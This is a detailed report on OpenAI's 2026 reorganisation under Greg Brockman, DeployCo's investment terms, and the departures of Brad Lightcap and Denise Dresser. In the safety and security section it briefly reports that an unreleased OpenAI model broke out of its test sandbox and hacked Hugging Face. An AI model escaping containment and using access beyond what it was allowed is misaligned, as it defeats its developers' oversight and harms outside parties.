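### The reorganisation of 15 May

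Under Simo, ChatGPT and Codex were separate products. OpenAI also sold developers access to its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies build the models into their own software. Brockman combined all three into one effort and divided the product organisation into four groups. AIChief's *OpenAI reshuffles leaders to conquer AI agent race* lists the groups and their heads.

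| Group | Head | Head's job before the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| Core product and platform | Thibault Sottiaux | Engineering lead for Codex |
| Critical enterprise industries | Nick Turley | Head of ChatGPT |
| Consumer, including health, commerce and personal finance | Ashley Alexander | Vice-president of healthcare products |
| Core infrastructure, ads, data science and growth | Vijaye Raji | Chief technology officer of applications |

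The first two appointments show that Brockman wanted to build on Codex, even though ChatGPT was by far the more popular product. He put an engineer from Codex in charge of the core product and moved the head of ChatGPT to business customers. Raji's group is an odd mixture of advertising and the infrastructure that every product runs on.

Brockman told staff in a memo that his main reason was OpenAI's product strategy for the year, which was to commit fully to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. He wrote that the company would therefore "invest in a single agentic platform" and merge ChatGPT and Codex into one product. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, appealed mostly to programmers, and Brockman wanted to "bring agents to ChatGPT scale" by giving one to the chatbot's users, who numbered about a billion.

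He explained the thinking at more length in September, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. One of his arguments was that chat makes poor use of better models. Someone who uses ChatGPT instead of a search engine may hardly notice a more intelligent model, because the old one could already answer most of their questions. But to book a trip, the model has to compare options, use several websites and recover from mistakes, so a better model will succeed more often. OpenAI spends enormous sums to make its models more capable, so it needs products in which the extra capability matters.

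The interviewer offered a more technical reason for building on Codex. A coding agent can record what it has done and what the user prefers in files, then read them later, even though the underlying model has learned nothing new. This gives it a working memory that an ordinary chatbot lacks. Brockman agreed that the method was surprisingly powerful. He said that notes and shorter texts had gone "unreasonably far", whereas two years earlier people would have expected to need models that could read much longer texts at once.

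Brockman also argued that OpenAI did not have enough computing power for everything it wanted to do, so it had to pick projects that helped one another. He gave Sora as an example of good technology that the company could not put ahead of its other work. He did not want separate consumer and enterprise products, saying, "We want to build one AGI, one system, one unified stack."

These are good reasons to share the underlying technology, but less convincing reasons to give everyone the same product. A hospital and a teenager doing homework can use the same model but want different interfaces. Brockman's structure partly reflects this by keeping separate groups for business and consumer needs.

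### What "scaling" covered

A "revenue-focused" reorganisation gave Brockman the whole "scaling" arm, according to Parekh's summary of The Verge's *It's Greg Brockman's OpenAI now*. Parekh describes the arm as "virtually every part of the commercial operation". He gives no date for the reorganisation, but places it between the start of Simo's leave and Dresser's departure in August.

Parekh clearly uses "scaling" to mean more than building computing capacity, which was already Brockman's job, under the same name, a year earlier. Other evidence supports this broader meaning. The Verge's *OpenAI's executive exodus has one big winner*, the transcript of an August podcast, describes Brockman as overseeing all the consumer and enterprise product teams as well as the infrastructure. In the same month, Brockman called Dresser, the head of sales, to tell her that her time at OpenAI was coming to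 an end.

Parekh is most likely referring to the 15 May reorganisation. In the podcast, Hayden Field listed four areas under Brockman. Three match groups he created that day, but the fourth is scaling, whereas the May list has enterprise industries instead. Brockman may have taken over sales later, because Dresser had been reporting to Simo, whose remaining duties OpenAI divided only in July. He therefore probably took over the commercial side in stages between mid-May and early August.

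| Date in 2026 | What Brockman gained | Who reported to him afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Security, in addition to computing | The heads of infrastructure and security |
| 3 April | Products, while Simo was away | Simo's product leaders as well |
| 15 May | Formal charge of products | Sottiaux, Turley, Alexander and Raji |
| 9 July | Products permanently, and part of Simo's other work | The same four |
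| Mid-May to early August | Most commercial operations | Dresser too (probably), until she left |

Three large areas stayed outside Brockman's control. Chen ran research, Friar ran finance, and Kwon ran strategy and government work. Some employees thought Brockman's influence was wider than this. Sottiaux told TechCrunch he liked to say that everyone reports to Greg in the end (Сизов, 2026, *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report). He was partly joking, but a head of product would hardly have said this about Brockman a year earlier.

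Brockman's title did not change. Journalists have called him OpenAI's product chief, its second-in-command and its day-to-day leader, but these describe his work, not his title. OpenAI made him president in May 2022, a new role at the time that combined coding with company strategy (OpenAI, 2022), and he was still president in December 2026. Simo had the grander title, which included "CEO", but Brockman now had most of her job and was also responsible for the data centres.

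### What OpenAI released

OpenAI released the super app, though not quite in the form it had planned in March, and seemingly in stages. In August Field still described it as something OpenAI was building and improving. By early September OpenAI had released a new ChatGPT, built on Codex, that Stratechery's interviewer called "a dramatic departure from the old one". Brockman mentioned ChatGPT Work as one of the first steps towards getting more out of the company's models. It is unclear whether the Atlas browser, which was part of the March plan, went into the same application.

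The interviewer doubted that the change was good for users. He asked whether OpenAI was "shipping the internal org chart", meaning that it had merged the products because it had merged the teams. He could see how one code base helped OpenAI, but said customers who had never used an agent would now have to find out what it was for. Brockman accepted that bringing a billion people along would take work, but said the AI could teach them, for example by recognising what a user was trying to do and suggesting a connection to another service.

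This is a reasonable hope, but there is little public evidence that it has worked. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people regularly give ChatGPT tasks to carry out, which is the number that would test Brockman's plan. Brockman spoke of a billion users in September, and *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) puts the figure at 1.2 billion a week by December. These totals count someone who asks for a recipe the same as someone whose agent spends an hour on a spreadsheet. Brockman also said that 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, but this is mostly the old kind of use, where people ask questions rather than assign tasks.

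On 3 September OpenAI announced Astra, a new model that Brockman considered much better at using a computer through the screen, keyboard and mouse. Until then, an agent usually needed a specially written connection to each piece of software. An agent that uses the screen as a person does can, in principle, work with almost any program, including old ones without such a connection. If this works reliably, it may matter more for the agent strategy than the merger of ChatGPT and Codex did. Astra came at least as much from Chen's research organisation as from Brockman's.

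OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August, according to 凤凰网科技's *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, and to about $50 billion by the end of November. Parekh, also drawing on the Financial Times, credits much of the summer's growth to GPT-5.6, a model that OpenAI priced well below Anthropic's most expensive one. A cheaper model could have sold well without any change to the organisation, so the revenue figures are weak evidence of whether Brockman's merger succeeded.

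### Revenue before users

The November figure was nearly 20% below OpenAI's target, which implies a target of a little over $60 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported the shortfall on 3 December. On the same day, Brockman sent staff a memo making "time-discounted revenue" the company's most important measure, according to Constantin, who cites Bloomberg.

Time-discounted revenue counts for less the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 30% a year, for example, a project expected to bring in $100 million in six months would be worth about $88 million today. One expected to bring in $140 million in two years would be worth about $83 million, so OpenAI should prefer the first. Brockman's actual discount rate is not public, but he told staff to plan around six months instead of two years, because "two years is an eternity in AI".

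He also told them to stop chasing "proxy metrics" such as weekly users, which "require a second step to turn into revenue". This was a marked change of emphasis from May, when he wanted to bring agents to ChatGPT's scale, and September, when he called ChatGPT's billion users an investment that would pay off as models improved. Such an investment is worth less to a company that heavily discounts future returns.

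OpenAI still planned to add users, and Brockman made exceptions for long-term work such as drug development and for staying at the frontier of reasoning models. But he was now doing more than running the products, because staff would normally expect a rule for choosing projects across the company to come from the chief executive.

### Should one person run this much?

Under Simo's April memo, disputes between products and business had to go to Altman. The new arrangement solved that problem by giving Brockman both sides, so he could decide for himself how many advertisements to put in ChatGPT or which product a large customer should get first. Parekh argues that the consolidation removed layers of decision-making and some high salaries before the IPO.

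This could help with computing power, for example. Suppose the Codex and consumer health teams both want the same chips. Simo could choose between them, but if she decided that both teams needed more chips, she had to ask Altman's side of the company for them. Brockman runs both the products and the data centres, so he can change both how the chips are divided and the plan for building more. He still cannot settle every dispute over computing power, because research does not report to him. Field said that research staff sometimes complain of getting too little while product staff want all of it.

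Altman also trusts Brockman. When the board dismissed Altman in 2023, Brockman resigned within hours. Field thinks this loyalty made Altman comfortable with giving him so much authority. A deputy can move faster when he doesn't have to check his decisions first and the chief executive rarely reverses them.

The new ChatGPT came out less than four months after the May reorganisation, which is some evidence that the product organisation moved quickly. However, Simo's division had been working on the super app since at least March, so it is impossible to say how much time the new structure saved.

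The risk of depending on one person is easier to demonstrate, because OpenAI had just experienced it when Simo fell ill. The company then gave most of her job to Brockman, who already had a large one. If he had to leave suddenly, OpenAI would lose the person in charge of its products, data centres and security.

Brockman's history also gives some grounds for concern. OpenAI relieved him of most of his management duties in 2019, when Altman became chief executive, according to Сизов. In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao credits him with important work on projects such as GPT-4 but describes him as disruptive and says he encouraged internal rivalries before the 2023 crisis. Brockman told Stratechery that he had since learned to help a team without writing the code himself. He has had several years to improve as a manager, but running most of a company is a demanding test of whether he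 has.

Field worries more about the breadth of the job. Consumer products, business software, health and personal finance handle data very differently, and she expects them to compete for limited money and computing power, so Brockman will have to disappoint some of them. She also thinks his politics could become a problem for OpenAI. He gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political group that supports President Trump, and Altman described the gift as a personal matter. It is harder to treat the gift as personal when the donor runs the company's daily operations. She thinks the donation will help OpenAI in Washington but hurt Brockman with his own staff.

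The claim about fewer layers is not true everywhere. Chris Malone, who ran OpenAI's data centres, used to report directly to Brockman. In a later reorganisation Sachin Katti, a vice-president, took charge of infrastructure, and Malone left in August. As Brockman's job grew, he needed more managers beneath him because he could not directly supervise everyone who used to report to several executives.

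Accounts also differ on how much authority he had. 凤凰网科技 cites two people close to OpenAI as saying that Simo remained active behind the scenes in August and spoke to employees almost every day. One person familiar with the company's internal politics said she was still controlling events. OpenAI said she was carrying out her advisory role as planned. The claim that she was in control rests on one anonymous person, and a former head of products might well talk to her old colleagues every day without controlling anything.

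On the whole, putting products and the business side under one executive was sensible, and probably better than the April committee. Giving Brockman the data centres and security as well is harder to justify. It saves some time, but it leaves OpenAI badly exposed if he falls ill or is wrong.

### Who oversees safety and security

Since March 2026, Chen's research organisation has been responsible for safety at OpenAI, and Brockman for security. Safety here means making sure that the AI models behave well and do not help people cause serious harm, while security means protecting the company's systems and models from intruders. There is no sign that either responsibility has moved since.

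OpenAI's safety organisation has changed a good deal below Chen. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July and that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president role. That vice-president presumably reports to Chen. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July. By mid-August, the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and the chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, had also left, Axios reported.

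The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether the preparedness team still exists. The team assesses whether a model could cause severe or catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in late July and moved its senior staff into other teams, where they covered particular dangers such as biology or hacking. OpenAI denied this and said that the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). They may partly disagree about wording, since a company can keep a team's name and duties after spreading its members around. Neither account settles the more important question of whether anyone still has the authority to say that a model is too dangerous to release.

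Brockman does not run safety, but it overlaps with security, which he does run, when OpenAI's models are good at hacking. During testing in May and June, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brockman had been in charge of security for only a few months. Stratechery's interviewer asked him why OpenAI had not used its own models to test the sandbox earlier. Brockman answered that the sandbox had been real and the model had found creative ways around it. He added that after the break-in, OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems and had used Astra to look for weaknesses in them.

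He was also making cybersecurity a larger part of OpenAI's work. On 3 September, the day OpenAI announced Astra, the company hosted 300 security leaders at its headquarters. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI is hosting 300 security leaders at its HQ on Thursday*, reported beforehand that Brockman was expected to announce wider access to the company's tools for critical infrastructure. In October the company published a plan for helping defenders, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Both efforts rest on the idea of a "defender's window", a limited period in which defenders can use advanced AI to repair their systems before attackers have anything as good.

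In November The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* connected this push with a dispute over safety. Brockman's September interview suggests that such a dispute could arise over who gets access. He criticised the instinct to "restrict access massively" when a model becomes good at hacking, because defenders lose time while they wait. Someone more worried about misuse would reply that wider access also gives attackers more chances to get the model, and that a mistake is difficult to undo. Both arguments are partly right, and the best policy depends on how well OpenAI can tell defenders from attackers and how quickly defenders repair the flaws the model finds.

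Brockman told Stratechery that safety, security and alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend) were requirements for development, like capability, and were almost becoming the bottleneck. There is no reason to think he was insincere, but he also has a commercial interest in wider access, which means more sales, and since December he has told staff to judge projects by how soon they bring in revenue. If Chen's safety staff want to hold a model back and Brockman wants to sell it, the first person with authority over both is Altman, who gave up direct oversight of safety in March.

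## What were Lightcap's special projects, and why did he leave?

Lightcap's job shrank as Brockman's grew, and he spent four months on special projects before announcing on 11 August 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI. Little is public about these projects except DeployCo, which OpenAI launched on 11 May as the OpenAI Deployment Company. OpenAI does not appear to have said which other deals Lightcap worked on after April.

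### How DeployCo works as a business

DeployCo sells the work of forward deployed engineers, who work inside a client company to build AI into its operations. Many large companies pay for AI models without getting much use out of them. A bank may give every employee ChatGPT and still process loan applications as it did before.

When it launched the company, OpenAI (2026) said the engineers typically start by working out where AI would be most valuable to the client. They then choose a few tasks with the client's managers, build and test systems for them, and connect OpenAI's models to the client's data, tools and controls. Colin Jarvis, who runs OpenAI's in-house programme of this kind, said a team usually has one to five engineers and works with a client for months or years, according to 赵 in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report of 31 July.

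Private equity firms buy companies, try to make them more profitable and later sell them. They are useful partners because each firm owns a group of potential customers and has a reason to push them towards AI. OpenAI said that DeployCo's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. The partners invest money and introduce these businesses to DeployCo. DeployCo earns from the engineers' work, and OpenAI gains users for its models.

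For example, DeployCo's engineers might spend six months building a system that reads claims and drafts decisions for an insurer owned by a private equity firm. The insurer would pay for the project and then keep paying for the OpenAI models inside the system. To switch to Anthropic's models later, it would have to rebuild some of the connections and test everything again. Axios explained in April that AI companies often make deals with private equity firms to get the businesses those firms own "dependent on their models", hoping those businesses will grow into big customers.

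The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company, a $10bn enterprise AI bet* (2026) called the result a "captive distribution channel". "Captive" is a little strong, because an owner can recommend a supplier, but the managers of each business still have to want the system and make it work. At least one of DeployCo's investors, Goldman Sachs, also backs a similar venture from Anthropic.

OpenAI had tried a version of this idea while Lightcap was still COO. In December 2025 it took a stake in Thrive Holdings, which Thrive Capital, one of OpenAI's main investors, had set up to start and buy companies that could benefit from AI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Takes Stake in Thrive Holdings, Adding to Circular Deals* (2025). OpenAI agreed to put its own teams inside those companies, starting with accounting and IT services. Lightcap said in OpenAI's announcement that the partnership was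 meant to show what happens when whole organisations adopt frontier AI quickly. DeployCo took the same approach with many more investors and businesses.

### From the April plan to the May launch

The venture already had a reported valuation of $10 billion when Simo sent her memo on 3 April, so some of the negotiating must have happened while Lightcap was COO. Later that month Quartz (2026) described the planned terms, citing the Financial Times and Reuters. The launch terms in the table come from OpenAI's announcement and Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026).

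| Term | Reported plan, April 2026 | At launch, 11 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the new money | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| New money | $4 billion from five outside investors | More than $4 billion, with 19 partners |
| OpenAI's own money | $500 million, with an option to add $1 billion | Not stated |
| Control | Super-voting shares for OpenAI | OpenAI owns a majority and has control |
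| Investors' return | 17.5% a year for five years | At least 17.5%, guaranteed, with a cap on profits |

Super-voting shares carry more votes than ordinary ones, so OpenAI could keep control even if it later sold most of its stake. OpenAI's announcement didn't mention the guaranteed return, which Axios reported separately. The Decoder's *OpenAI raises over $4 billion for new enterprise deployment venture* also mentions the guarantee. It says OpenAI had an option to add up to $1.5 billion, but Quartz gives $1.5 billion as the total, including the first $500 million, which is probably what The Decoder meant.

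The investment firm TPG led the group, and Advent International, Bain Capital and Brookfield ranked next. Other investors included Goldman Sachs, SoftBank and the Spanish bank BBVA. OpenAI's announcement names only 15 of the 19 partners. Advent International's copy, *OpenAI launches the OpenAI Deployment Company to help businesses build around intelligence*, names a sixteenth, Thrive.

Three consultancies, Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey, also invested, even though DeployCo does work that they might otherwise sell. Axios offered a generous explanation, that they would learn about OpenAI's plans and tell their clients, and a cynical one, that OpenAI had persuaded them to help fund their own replacement. OpenAI stood to gain too. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told the Wall Street Journal that AI laboratories lack the consultants' direct access to boards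 and top executives. OpenAI replied that it often talks to boards about AI.

### What the investors bought

A "pre-money" valuation is what investors agree a company is worth before they pay in. DeployCo's was $10 billion. Adding $4 billion of new money makes it worth $14 billion, so the investors who put in that money get 4/14 of the company, about 28.6%. That leaves about 71.4% for OpenAI and any other existing shareholders. If $10 billion had been the value after the investment, the same $4 billion would have bought 40%.

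The true share may differ slightly, because OpenAI said "more than $4 billion" and it is unclear whether this includes any of its own money. If outsiders paid exactly $4 billion and OpenAI added $500 million on the same terms, the outsiders would hold about 27.6%. OpenAI has a comfortable majority in either case.

The guarantee matters more than these small differences. At 17.5% a year, investors who put in $4 billion are owed $700 million for the first year. If the return compounds and they withdraw nothing for five years, they are owed about $9 billion at the end. For a 28.6% stake to be worth that much, DeployCo would have to be worth about $31 billion, more than twice its value at launch. If it were worth less, someone would have to cover the shortfall, and Quartz describes the guarantee as OpenAI's own commitment. The full terms are not public, so OpenAI may be less exposed than this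 suggests.

Still, a guaranteed return with a cap on profits looks more like an expensive loan than an ordinary purchase of shares, and OpenAI was partly paying the investors for access to their companies. The $14 billion valuation is also weak evidence of what the business is worth, because investors with this much protection have less reason to argue about the price.

### Tomoro, Northslope and the first customers

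On the day of the launch, OpenAI announced that it had agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm that had built AI systems for the supermarket chain Tesco, the airline Virgin Atlantic and the games company Supercell. Tomoro would bring about 150 engineers and other deployment specialists. The deal still needed regulatory approval, and OpenAI expected it to take some months to close, although Axios wrote that DeployCo had "already bought" the firm.

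In July DeployCo agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, which would add hundreds more engineers, according to Dina (2026, *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*). OpenAI did not disclose the price, and this purchase also needed clearance. Dina's statement that OpenAI "seeded" DeployCo with $4 billion for acquisitions is misleading, because under the plan reported in April that money came from the outside investors.

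DeployCo's chief technology officer is Arnaud Fournier, who previously led a team of more than 100 forward deployed engineers at OpenAI. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly named a chief executive for DeployCo. Some OpenAI engineers were to join DeployCo temporarily while it grew.

At the end of July, almost three months after the launch, DeployCo was still choosing its first customers, 赵 reports. It planned to give priority to companies that had long worked with OpenAI. This is slightly surprising, since DeployCo's investors were supposed to bring in new customers, but it makes sense if DeployCo wanted early successes.

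BBVA offers the best available example of what the engineers can do. The bank's staff had spent months on an AI tool for analysing credit risk. An OpenAI engineer showed them a different way to build it, which included AI agents that check the work of other agents, and the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%.

That is a large improvement, though the tool was still wrong in about one case in five, so a bank would presumably want people to check its answers. BBVA is also an investor in DeployCo, and the engineer came from OpenAI's existing programme. The example shows that the method can work, but it is weak evidence of how well DeployCo itself performs.

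DeployCo will also find it hard to reach all its partners' businesses. If it had 400 engineers in teams of four, it could serve 100 clients at a time, or 5% of the 2,000. To grow much faster, it would have to buy more firms or reuse systems from one client to the next. OpenAI hopes to do the latter. It has also put $150 million into a separate network of consultancies, including Boston Consulting Group and Accenture, that help to sell and install its products.

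DeployCo also has competitors. Anthropic formed a company called Ode with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. Ode has about 160 engineers and belongs to a $1.5 billion joint venture, according to Parekh. Microsoft and Amazon have announced similar programmes. Peter McGoohan, a partner at TPG, thinks the market for AI services will eventually be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which would leave room for several such companies, though TPG has invested in one of them.

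As of December 2026, DeployCo does not appear to have published its revenue, its number of customers or the results of any of its own projects. In its first three months, it raised a great deal of money and arranged to add many engineers through acquisitions. It is still unknown whether it can turn them into a profitable business, let alone one that justifies a 17.5% return.

### What Lightcap did at DeployCo

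Bloomberg reported in April that one of Lightcap's main tasks would be to oversee OpenAI's push to sell software through the venture. There is little evidence of what he did after that. OpenAI's launch announcement does not mention him. Dresser was the OpenAI executive who commented on the launch, according to TechWyse's *OpenAI Launches $4 Billion Deployment Company to Embed AI Engineers*.

DeployCo sells to businesses and Dresser was in charge of sales, so she was a natural choice to explain it to customers even if Lightcap still had the project. Lightcap probably worked mostly on the terms and the investors, since deals were his speciality. Once the investors had signed, DeployCo needed someone to run it, and there is no sign that Lightcap took that job.

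The Next Web's *Brad Lightcap is leaving OpenAI after eight years to start something new* says Lightcap's "fingerprints" are on DeployCo and the integration of io, the hardware company founded by the designer Jony Ive. But the only detail it gives about his involvement with io is that he publicly welcomed the team in 2025, well before his special projects role began, which is weak evidence that the integration was one of those projects.

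### The departure

Lightcap told OpenAI's staff on 11 August that he was leaving to "start something new", and posted the news on X the same day. He planned to stay for a few more weeks. He wrote that in the preceding months he had been "focused on the next horizon" and on problems that might "stand in the way" of OpenAI's vision for AGI (Forlini, 2026, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*).

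He described the problems only as "a few important new things the world will need to get right", and said he would have more to share soon. He also said he was "not going far" and believed in OpenAI "more than ever". He mentioned no disagreement and did not complain about the change to his job in April.

Altman replied on X that Lightcap was one of the few people who had understood the idea when OpenAI still sounded "totally crazy", and that the company would not be where it was without him, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Faces Another Exit*. A Chinese report, 王 (2026), *突发：OpenAI“1号商务员工”离职，或将创业*, adds that Altman thanked Lightcap and looked forward to continuing to work with him. The first reports had said that Altman had not commented publicly, which The Next Web found unusual for a chief executive who tends to write warmly about departing colleagues.

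According to 王, Altman asked Lightcap in 2018 to help him find someone to manage OpenAI's finances. Lightcap interviewed more than 20 people, none of whom wanted the job, so he took it himself.

Lightcap does not appear to have announced his new venture by December 2026. "Start something new" most naturally means a new company, which is how 王 reads it, but it could also be a fund or a nonprofit. Forlini speculates that it might involve politics, infrastructure or public adoption of AI, and thinks it would be a major shock if Lightcap joined a rival lab. His promise to help OpenAI "from a different vantage point" and Altman's reply suggest that the venture might work with OpenAI, though people often say such things when they part on good terms.

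### Did he leave because of the share sale?

The day before Lightcap's announcement, OpenAI closed a $7 billion tender offer, which let employees sell some of their shares. Forlini thinks it "possible, if not probable" that Lightcap made a lot of money from it. Two former employees told her that many people, including some outside the leadership, had made around $10 million each from such sales, and Lightcap had been at OpenAI long enough to hold many more shares than most.

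This is speculation, because nobody has reported whether Lightcap sold any shares, but the timing is suggestive. Someone who already planned to leave would have had a good reason to wait until the sale was over. That would explain why he announced his departure that week, but not why he wanted to leave.

The Next Web argues that executives do not usually leave just before an IPO without a reason. OpenAI had filed confidentially in June for an IPO that could value it at more than $1 trillion. But people who leave a company generally keep the shares they have already earned, so Lightcap could still profit from the IPO. He may have given up shares he would have earned by staying, but it is impossible to judge how much that cost him without knowing his contract.

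### A chosen focus or a step down?

Lightcap had less power after April. A year earlier, OpenAI had put him in charge of the whole business and its day-to-day operations. The organisation he built to win and look after customers grew from about 50 people to more than 700 in the 18 months to mid-2025, according to NDTV. In April he gave up most of this work. Open Magazine, citing Reuters, says OpenAI did not expect his departure to affect its operations much, because he no longer managed large teams day to day.

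It is unclear whether he wanted the change. Simo wrote that he had "decided" to make it, but companies nearly always describe such moves this way, so her wording is weak evidence. His work before April is better evidence. He had spoken for OpenAI on the Thrive Holdings deal, and DeployCo was a larger deal of the same kind. Ticong (2026) notes in *Top OpenAI Executive Brad Lightcap Departs After Nearly Eight Years* that as COO he oversaw key partnerships and the global deployment of OpenAI's products, so he kept a part of the job that he knew well. OpenAI also trusted him with a $4 billion deal and let him report to Altman, which companies don't usually do with an executive they want to remove.

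On the other hand, Lightcap's position had already weakened once, when Altman announced that Simo would run the business. An ambitious executive might well have found this frustrating, and Lightcap could have given up operations in response to having a new boss. He has not said so publicly. He stayed for more than a year after the announcement, so if Simo's arrival was the reason, he did not act on it quickly.

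His quick exit suggests that he didn't expect to stay in special projects for years. Open Magazine describes his departure as the end of a transition that began in April, which is plausible. He said he had been thinking about what came next for a few months, which would mean he started around the time of the move or soon after. He may have planned in April to finish DeployCo and then leave, or he may equally have lost interest once the deal was done and he had no large team to return to.

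Brockman's call to Dresser suggests that OpenAI pushed her out, but nothing similar is on record for Lightcap. Axios could give the impression that he was pushed out too, because it lists his exit among personnel changes that it says were driven by strategy. The April move reduced his authority, but he most likely accepted it willingly, perhaps because he already expected to leave.

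## Who took over sales, operations and government work?

In April, Simo asked Kwon, Friar and Dresser to "hold down the fort" on the business side. Kwon and Friar kept their posts, took on more work and were still at OpenAI in December 2026. Dresser had gained the most in April, but in August OpenAI replaced her with a sales chief whom Brockman had chosen.

### Dresser's enlarged job

OpenAI had hired Dresser to run sales and look after existing business customers. In April she took on most of the COO's remaining duties. By August she oversaw a commercial organisation of roughly 1,200 people, according to *Who is Dali Rajic, OpenAI’s new chief revenue officer?* (Forlini, 2026). That was more than a quarter of the company, which had about 4,500 employees in July according to Palazzolo's organisation chart for The Information (2026).

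Dresser probably had four bosses in eight months. Lightcap was most likely the first. The April memo had her report to Simo, who went on leave at once, so Dresser probably reported to Altman for the next three months. Forlini reports that Brockman took over the revenue organisation in early July. He therefore seems to have taken over sales at about the time Simo gave up her full-time job, not in his May reorganisation.

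A former employee told Forlini that Dresser pushed hard to change how the organisation worked, for example by trying to set up reliable, detailed sales reports. She travelled constantly to meet possible clients and sometimes rang a colleague late at night on weekends. She also became the public face of OpenAI's business products. Axios reported that she was the main presenter at an event about companies' use of AI, where she interviewed Altman on stage.

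Under her, Kaylin Voss ran sales in the Americas and grouped customers by industry, such as telecommunications, retail and manufacturing. A team that sells only to retailers can learn which uses of AI save them money, then pitch those uses to other retailers. Voss also wanted customers to use the products more and to see the return they were getting.

### How sales did under Dresser

OpenAI (2026) reported that more than two million businesses used its products in August 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, and credited Dresser with helping to make this possible. She worked there for about eight of those twelve months. A bank and a three-person design studio each count as one business, so revenue is a better measure.

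In January Friar said that business customers made up about 40% of OpenAI's business and predicted that their share would approach 50% by the end of the year. In April Dresser said the company was on track, according to the Chinese report *OpenAI首席营收官突然离职* (财联社, 2026). On 14 August, the day after the company announced Dresser's departure, Friar told investors that businesses were already bringing in more than consumers.

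OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August. If the business share went from 40% to just over half, business revenue roughly doubled, from about $10 billion to about $20 billion.

Axios reported that annualised revenue from business customers jumped 32% in July alone, mostly because of large companies. A 32% rise to $20 billion implies a starting point of about $15 billion, so July may account for nearly half of the year's increase. Brockman took over sales that month, and OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.6 model was also attracting customers that summer. Dresser's teams had to sign and serve these customers, and large companies often take months to decide, so some of July's revenue probably came from work her teams had done in the spring. But her contribution cannot be separated from the model's.

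### Two accounts of her exit

OpenAI announced on 13 August that Dresser would leave "to pursue other opportunities" after a transition period. Dresser used the same phrase on LinkedIn, where she wrote that she had "made the difficult decision" to go. The Next Web's *OpenAI is not just replacing its revenue chief* pointed out that neither gave a further reason.

The Information gave a different account in November, reporting that Brockman had called Dresser in August to tell her that her time at OpenAI was ending.

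These accounts differ on who made the decision, and The Information's is more convincing. OpenAI named Dresser's successor, Dali Rajic, in the same announcement, and he started 11 days later. Recruiting someone that senior usually takes weeks, so Brockman had probably begun looking in July. OpenAI could also have found a successor in time if Dresser had quietly resigned earlier in the summer, but then Brockman would not have needed to make that decision. Dresser's statement may still be literally true, because companies often let executives resign instead of firing them. She did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment.

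It is less clear why Brockman wanted her to go. One of Axios' sources described the summer's departures as a long-overdue clearing of "underperforming leadership". The source did not single out Dresser, and that would be a harsh verdict on her given the sales figures. The day before, Axios had given a milder explanation, saying that Dresser helped OpenAI catch up with its competitors and that Rajic's job was to make it grow even faster.

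OpenAI also announced a partnership with Chad Peets and RPT Partners, a firm that recruits sales leaders. The Next Web took this as a sign that the company was unhappy with its sales organisation. That may be so, but OpenAI had also doubled its business customers in a year and would need more salespeople even if it were satisfied with its current ones.

The most likely explanation for Dresser's exit is that Brockman wanted to choose his own head of sales. He had overseen her organisation for only about six weeks when OpenAI announced she was leaving, a short time to judge her results, though he had worked alongside her since December.

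Voss resigned a week after the announcement and five months after joining OpenAI, according to The Information's *Key OpenAI Sales Executive Kaylin Voss Resigns*. She had been chief revenue officer at Slack, Dresser's old company, and was going back to Slack's owner, Salesforce. OpenAI lost its head of sales and the person who ran its sales in the Americas within about a week.

### Dali Rajic

OpenAI hired Rajic, then 53, from Wiz, where he had been president and chief operating officer. Google had bought Wiz, a cloud security company, for $32 billion earlier in 2026. Josh Kushner of Thrive Capital introduced Rajic to OpenAI, and Brockman decided to hire him.

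He made his name at AppDynamics, whose software monitors how well other applications run. He joined in 2012 to lead sales and rose to chief revenue officer. In January 2017 AppDynamics was about to go public when Cisco agreed to buy it for $3.7 billion. He then held senior posts at two security companies, first Zscaler and, from 2024, Wiz. He therefore knows how to prepare a sales force for an IPO and has spent years selling security products, which Brockman wants OpenAI to sell more of. OpenAI's main security programme is called Daybreak.

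Rajic treats sales as a science more than an art, former colleagues told Forlini. He follows a method called MEDDPICC, which three salesmen at the software company PTC created in 1996. The letters stand for eight parts of a sale:

| Part | What the salesperson needs to know |
|---|---|
| Metrics | How much the customer would gain, in numbers |
| Economic buyer | Who controls the money |
| Decision criteria | What the customer will judge the product on |
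| Decision process | Who has to agree, and in what order |
| Paper process | Which contracts and legal checks are needed |
| Identify pain | Which problem the customer wants to solve |
| Champion | Who inside the company is arguing for the product |
| Competition | What else the customer might choose |

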